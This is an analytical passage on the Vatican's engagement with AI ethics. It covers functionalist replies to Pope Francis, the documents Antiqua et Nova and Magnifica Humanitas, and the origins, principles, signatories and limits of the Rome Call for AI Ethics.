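Functionalists reply that human intelligence is functional too. They think a mental state is defined by its role. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature cry out, protect the wound and avoid the cause in future. If a machine had states connected in the same way, it would have the same mental states, whatever it was made of. On this view, calling a machine "merely functional" doesn't distinguish it from a human.

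Functionalists can also reject the Turing test, which the note criticises for judging a system only by its behaviour. A machine that looked up every reply in an impossibly large table of ready-made answers might pass the test, but a functionalist can say that it isn't intelligent, because nothing inside it is organised like thinking. The objection that the test ignores how responses are produced is a good one, but functionalists can make it too.

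Functionalism is weakest at explaining experience. A complete description of what pain does seems to leave out why it hurts. Francis raised this problem when he said that functional explanations miss consciousness, and many nonreligious philosophers agree with him. But the problem does not establish his conclusion about machines. If nobody can explain how brain tissue gives rise to experience, nobody can show that silicon is unable to do the same. The claim that the whole is superior to the parts does not help either, because a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, also does things that none of its parts can do.

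Francis therefore needs a further premise that applies to people and not to machines. Catholic teaching has one, the spiritual soul, and the Vatican note uses it, attributing to the soul both free will and the intellect's ability to reach beyond the material world. This may settle the matter for a Catholic, but an atheist has no reason to accept it, which is awkward because the argument is meant to help find common ground.

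Paglia said that algorithms have no anchor in a human body, and the Vatican note contrasts human learning through the senses, emotions and relationships with that of AI, "lacking a physical body". Robots do have bodies, with cameras and motors that can break, so this was an odd distinction to draw at a meeting about them, even if it might seem one that everyone could accept. The argument is stronger when it is about living bodies. An animal has to keep itself alive, so things matter to it, whereas a robot can be indifferent to its own destruction. That is a real difference between people and today's machines, but engineers might be able to remove it.

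AI progress since 2019 bears on part of the claim. The Vatican note attributes only "calculative thinking rather than critical thinking" to machines, and describes human thought as a creative process that "eludes programming". By late 2026, however, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Mathematicians regard a proof as creative when generations of their colleagues have failed to find it, and the AI systems could not have memorised these proofs because none existed. The note's description of AI systems as typically designed for "specific and limited functions" is also out of date, since the same general model can now write software, translate and discuss a poem.

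A defender of Francis can answer that the machine found the proof but nobody inside it understood the proof. This position is coherent, but it shifts the claim from what machines can do to whether they experience anything while doing it. No achievement could refute that claim, and theorems are not evidence for or against it.

Most of what Francis and Paglia wanted in practice does not depend on whether a program is conscious. Either way, a hospital deciding whether to follow a program's advice needs to know how often the program is wrong, for which patients, and who will be responsible for its mistakes.

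### *Antiqua et Nova* and *Magnifica Humanitas*

The Vatican dicasteries (departments) for doctrine and for culture and education issued *Antiqua et Nova* on 28 January 2025 with Francis's approval. It kept the 2019 claim but stated it more strongly. Francis had said that the name "artificial intelligence" might mislead, while *Antiqua et Nova* says that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think". It also says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves a little room for future AI to do so, but this is hard to reconcile with its view that even a future general intelligence would remain merely functional.

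The dicasteries also answered Francis's call to understand intelligence better, mostly with old concepts. Following Thomas Aquinas, they distinguished reason, which works towards a judgement step by step, from intellect, which grasps a truth directly. For example, someone may follow every step of a proof before seeing why it is true. It is hard to tell from outside whether a person has grasped a truth in this way, and the dicasteries did not explain how to tell whether a machine has.

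The dicasteries' most important addition is the moral argument that if people equate human intelligence with what AI does, they may start to value one another by the work they can perform. The dicasteries insisted that a person's worth does not depend on abilities, citing an unborn child, an unconscious person and an older person who is suffering. This makes more explicit what Francis feared when he spoke of devices deciding the value of life. The argument is a good reason not to base human worth on intelligence, but it is not evidence against functionalism, because someone can hold that intelligence is a matter of function and still think that every person counts equally.

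None of the note's 215 footnotes cites the address of 25 February 2019 (Holy See Press Office, 2025). The note repeats that address's remark that the word "intelligence" can mislead, but the dicasteries credited it to a message Francis wrote in January 2024. They cited his address to the Academy of 28 February 2020 four times. They also cited a speech he gave in September 2019 to a seminar on the digital age, so age does not explain the omission. Filipović, in *Antiqua et nova*, describes the note as a summary of what popes and Vatican bodies had already been saying about AI for several years.

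On 15 May 2026, Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. It was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). An encyclical carries more authority than a speech to an academy or a note from two dicasteries.

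In 2019 Francis said that devices lack *human* quality, which could be true even of a conscious machine if its experience were nothing like ours. Leo XIV went further in October 2026 when he quoted the claim that AI systems have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. That claim rules out machine experience of any kind, so it is harder to defend.

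## From the assembly to the Rome Call

On 13 February 2019, twelve days before the robotics assembly opened, Pope Francis met Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, for half an hour in the lobby of the papal residence. They discussed AI and the common good, as well as the digital divide. Smith and Paglia also told him about a prize for the best doctoral dissertation on AI and ethics. According to the Jesuit magazine America (2019), the winner would receive 6,000 euros and the runner-up 4,000, and the winner would present the thesis at the Academy's assembly in February 2020. Smith said he would attend too.

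The Academy therefore had a theme and a prominent guest for 2020 before the 2019 assembly began. Paglia told the roboticists in his opening address that AI would be the next year's subject because it was "closely connected with this meeting".

The proceedings of the robotics workshop came out between the two assemblies. On 26 February 2020, Paglia told the members that the "recently published" volume was among their conference papers (Paglia 2020, *2020 General Assembly of the Pontifical Academy For Life Opening Address*). The bookseller's date of November 2020 is therefore too late for the first printing and may only be when the shop began to stock the book. The record of Agius's chapter gives 2019, so the volume probably appeared late that year or early in 2020.

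The second assembly, "The 'good' algorithm? Artificial Intelligence: Ethics, Law, Health", opened on 26 February 2020. At the press conference the day before, Benanti said that earlier industrial revolutions had replaced muscles and assembly-line work, while AI was about to automate cognition. He thought this might bring "the end of the middle class". He added that the most efficient algorithms are the ones people understand least, according to the Holy See Press Office's published text.

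The Rome Call was signed on 28 February. Paglia read out the Pope's speech, *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly of the Pontifical Academy* (Francis, 2020). Francis complained that a select few know everything about us while we know nothing about them. He said it was not enough to trust the moral sense of researchers and developers, and wanted "intermediate social bodies" to express the ethical concerns of users and educators. He did not say which bodies he meant, though consumer groups, trade unions and parents' associations would all fit.

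### Where the Rome Call came from

Paglia told the members in 2020 that their journey had begun with the roboethics workshop and that they would work from that "existing framework" as they turned to AI. His account partly fits the dates. Journalists had reported the two-year plan in January 2019, so Smith's visit in February did not put AI on the Academy's agenda.

Another account gives more weight to the Academy's contacts with technology companies, which predated the workshop. A joint prize takes time to arrange. *That Time Microsoft President Brad Smith Met the Pope* (Dobush, 2019) reproduces a message that Smith posted about his afternoon at the Vatican after meeting the Pope, in which he tagged Benanti, Paglia and the Academy. In May 2026, PBS (2026) described a "decade-long effort" by the Vatican to engage Silicon Valley, which would have begun around 2016.

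Paglia's own speech also supports this second account. He said that Microsoft's and IBM's leaders were present as a result of "an intense process of listening and dialogue", which had also led to the decision to launch the Call. His remark about the framework was about the assembly's study of AI.

The robotics workshop was probably useful preparation, since Paglia admitted that many members had known nothing about these issues. But the company contacts better explain why the Academy produced a document for companies to sign as well as another volume of proceedings. Smith could still have come if the Academy had skipped robots and started with AI. Without any company's interest, the Academy would have held an assembly on AI but probably would not have produced the Rome Call in its present form. Drafts or letters could change this judgement, for example if they showed that a clause came from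 a discussion in 2019.

It is harder to tell how much the companies shaped the wording. IBM has pointed out that the Call's six principles also appear in its own Principles for Trust and Transparency, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because such principles were common by then. A review for the Council of Europe (2020) covered 116 documents on AI ethics and found growing agreement on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Paglia said that outside experts and some Academy members had worked on the text, and that the Academy had submitted it to the Vatican's Secretariat of State for approval. The passage asking for AI to help secure sustainable food systems does look like a signatory's contribution, because the subject is unusual for a short AI charter and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) signed the Call.

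### What the signatories agreed to

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a few pages long. Its three parts cover ethics, education and rights, though Paglia and Francis called the last one law. Paglia stressed that it was "not an official text of the Academy". The Academy proposed it and he endorsed it, but its commitments are shared by all who sign.

The first signatories were Paglia, Smith, John Kelly III of IBM, Qu Dongyu of the FAO and Paola Pisano for the Italian government. Kahn's *Fortune* report, *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (2020), also lists David Sassoli, the president of the European Parliament. But Rome Call's official release, *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), mentions Sassoli only as a participant in the ceremony, so he probably did not sign.

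In the ethics part, the signatories agree that AI must never exploit people and that people must know when they are dealing with a machine. In the education part, they call for new school curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology, and for offline services that older people can still use. In the part on rights, they propose a "duty of explanation", which would cover an algorithm's purpose as well as the criteria it uses, and call for new regulation of riskier technologies such as facial recognition.

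The six principles come at the end. The initiative's website now has a shorter version, Rome Call's *The call*, and the wording has changed:

| Principle | Text of 2020 | Later summary |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must be explainable "in principle" | AI systems must be understandable to all |
| Inclusion | Developers must consider the needs of all human beings | Systems must not discriminate against anyone |
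| Responsibility (later "accountability") | Designers and deployers must proceed responsibly and transparently | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does |
| Impartiality | No creating bias or acting on it | No creating biases or following them |
| Reliability | Systems must work reliably | AI must be reliable |
| Security and privacy | Systems must be secure and respect users' privacy | The same |

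The new version is stricter on transparency. A company could meet the 2020 wording by explaining a system to its own engineers, but the new wording requires that everyone can understand it, and nobody has made a large AI model that meets that standard. The line on accountability is also stronger. It addresses Agius's worry in 2019 that responsibility might be lost as robots become more autonomous, but it does not specify who should be responsible.

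### What carried over from 2019

The Call kept the robotics assembly's themes of human dignity and human responsibility. The signatories also kept the view that machines differ from people, referring to technologies that "behave like rational actors but are in no way human".

The basis for agreement changed more. In 2019 Francis linked the search for shared criteria to both natural law and human rights. In 2020 he again mentioned the Church's social teaching, but called human rights "an important point of convergence". The Call cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights three times and never mentions God or the Church. This was sensible, because a company or government can accept the Declaration without accepting any Catholic doctrine.

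The Call does not mention robots, androids, artificial bodies or machines that look after the old. Older people appear only as learners and users of services. The change of subject from robots to AI explains some of these omissions, since most AI has no body. It does not explain why the signatories left out health, which was in the title of the assembly, or autonomous weapons, which Agius and Casalone had discussed in 2019. General wording is easier to sign, and Kahn noted that Microsoft had just won a large cloud-computing contract from the Pentagon, but it is a guess whether either affected the text.

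The Academy took up the subject of the human body again three years later, at an assembly on converging technologies. At the closing press conference, Paglia recalled Ishiguro telling the robotics assembly that today's humanity was the last organic generation and the next would be synthetic, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference to present the results of the 28th General Assembly* (2023).

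### Can ethics be computed?

In 2019 Opio denied that anyone could program ethics into a robot. A year later Benanti said that "we need a way to make good and bad evaluations computable". He explained that machines already choose based on values, but these are the numerical values of data. He therefore proposed that engineers find numbers that stand for ethical values and feed those to the algorithm, an approach he called algor-ethics.

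The two positions are compatible, because Opio denied that a robot can deliberate as a moral agent does, while Benanti only wanted machines that support people without replacing them. A bank, for example, can prevent its lending program from using an applicant's religion.

But Benanti's proposal is harder to carry out than this example suggests, because people have to decide which number stands for a value. Suppose the bank's program predicts who will fail to repay in two groups of 100 applicants, where 50 people in group A would default but only 20 in group B. In both groups, the program flags 80% of the people who would default and, by mistake, 20% of those who would repay. These equal rates seem impartial, but a flagged applicant from group B is much more likely to lose a loan unfairly. In group A, the program flags 40 defaulters and 10 good payers, so 80% of its flags are right. In group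 B, it flags 16 defaulters and 16 good payers, so only half are right.

The bank could adjust the program so that a flag was equally likely to be correct in both groups, but then the error rates would differ. As long as the program flags some good payers by mistake and the groups default at different rates, it cannot be impartial in both senses. The Rome Call requires impartiality but does not specify which kind. Someone has to choose and defend the choice, and Opio thought machines could not do this deliberation. Benanti seems to have seen the difficulty, since he warned in the same speech that turning human problems into equations creates an illusion that computers can solve them.

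Developers have since found a way to give machines principles without writing a formula for each one. Anthropic, for instance, trains its models on principles written in ordinary English, and the training adjusts the numbers inside the model. This is close to what Benanti asked for. But nobody can yet interpret those numbers well enough to confirm that the model has learned a principle as intended, so developers have to test how the model behaves.

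The term algor-ethics has also become looser. In 2020 Francis described it as a new discipline for reviewing how people and technology interact, and the Call uses it to mean "the ethical use of AI". In a January 2023 speech, quoted in the RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024), he described it as ethical reflection on the use of algorithms. Opio could have accepted all three meanings. Renzo Pegoraro, who became the Academy's president in 2025, combines the two positions. He promotes algor-ethics, but said in May 2026 that AI "cannot decide on its own what is right", according to Rome Call's *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026).

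### Principles that bind no one

Kahn predicted on the day of the signing that critics would find the Call vague, impractical and short on enforcement mechanisms. He asked whether an algorithm had to be explainable to its creators, its users or the people it affected. He also noted that neither Microsoft nor IBM had said whether it would police what customers ran on its cloud services. The Council of Europe's review similarly criticized guidelines of this kind for sharing generic principles but differing sharply on what to do in practice.

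Paglia had accepted part of this criticism in advance. In his speech at the signing, he said that appealing to ethical principles after a product exists is "almost useless", so ethics had to accompany the whole production cycle, beginning with the choice of projects to invest in (Paglia, 2020, *2020 General Assembly of The Pontifical Academy for Life*). He also said that signing would cost companies money and was only a first step. When the software company Salesforce signed in October 2025, Pegoraro said that the point was to translate ethics into practice (Rome Call, 2025).

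These replies explain the Academy's hopes but do not answer the objection. The Call contains no duty to report, no audit and no procedure for expelling a company that ignores it. A better defence is that the signatories ask for regulation, and Francis told them that developers' good intentions were not enough. A signatory should therefore find it more embarrassing to lobby against rules on facial recognition. Researchers could check this by comparing the lobbying records of signatories with those of similar companies that did not sign.

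One case suggests that the Rome Call influenced a signatory, but it is poor evidence. In June 2020, less than four months after signing, IBM told the US Congress in a letter that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition software. IBM sent the letter during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and in it appealed to its own principles, not to the Rome Call.

### The Rome Call in late 2026

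Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation in April 2021 to promote the Call. Eight universities signed in October 2022, and Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in January 2023. The networking equipment maker Cisco signed in April 2024. Vatican News (2024) reported that Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, endorsed the Call that spring. In July 2024 the Academy took the Call to Hiroshima for a meeting of eleven world religions, which brought sixteen new signatories, according to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024).

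The chipmaker Qualcomm signed in June 2025, four months before Salesforce, and smaller organisations were still joining in January 2026. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest AI models, are not among the signatories that the Academy names. Microsoft is the only one of the largest technology companies on its list. The Call has spread further among religions and universities than among the companies that develop frontier AI.

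In May 2026 the technology news site *The Next Web* reported in *Pope Leo’s first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology* that Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* "formally supersedes" the Call. This seems wrong, because an encyclical is Church teaching, whereas the Call is a voluntary agreement that includes companies and other religions. On the day the encyclical came out, Pegoraro said that the Call "finds very strong confirmation today". In June 2026 the interfaith organisation Religions for Peace (2026) was still using the Call's six principles, and on 16 November the Academy signed a cooperation agreement on AI ethics with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, according to the Rome Call website.

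The Vatican's emphasis has nevertheless moved from voluntary commitments towards law. Leo wrote in the encyclical that it is "not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract" and called for robust legal frameworks and independent oversight. Spadaro (2026) reports in *Magnifica Humanitas* that Leo set up a commission on AI, made up of seven Vatican institutions, the day after he signed the encyclical.
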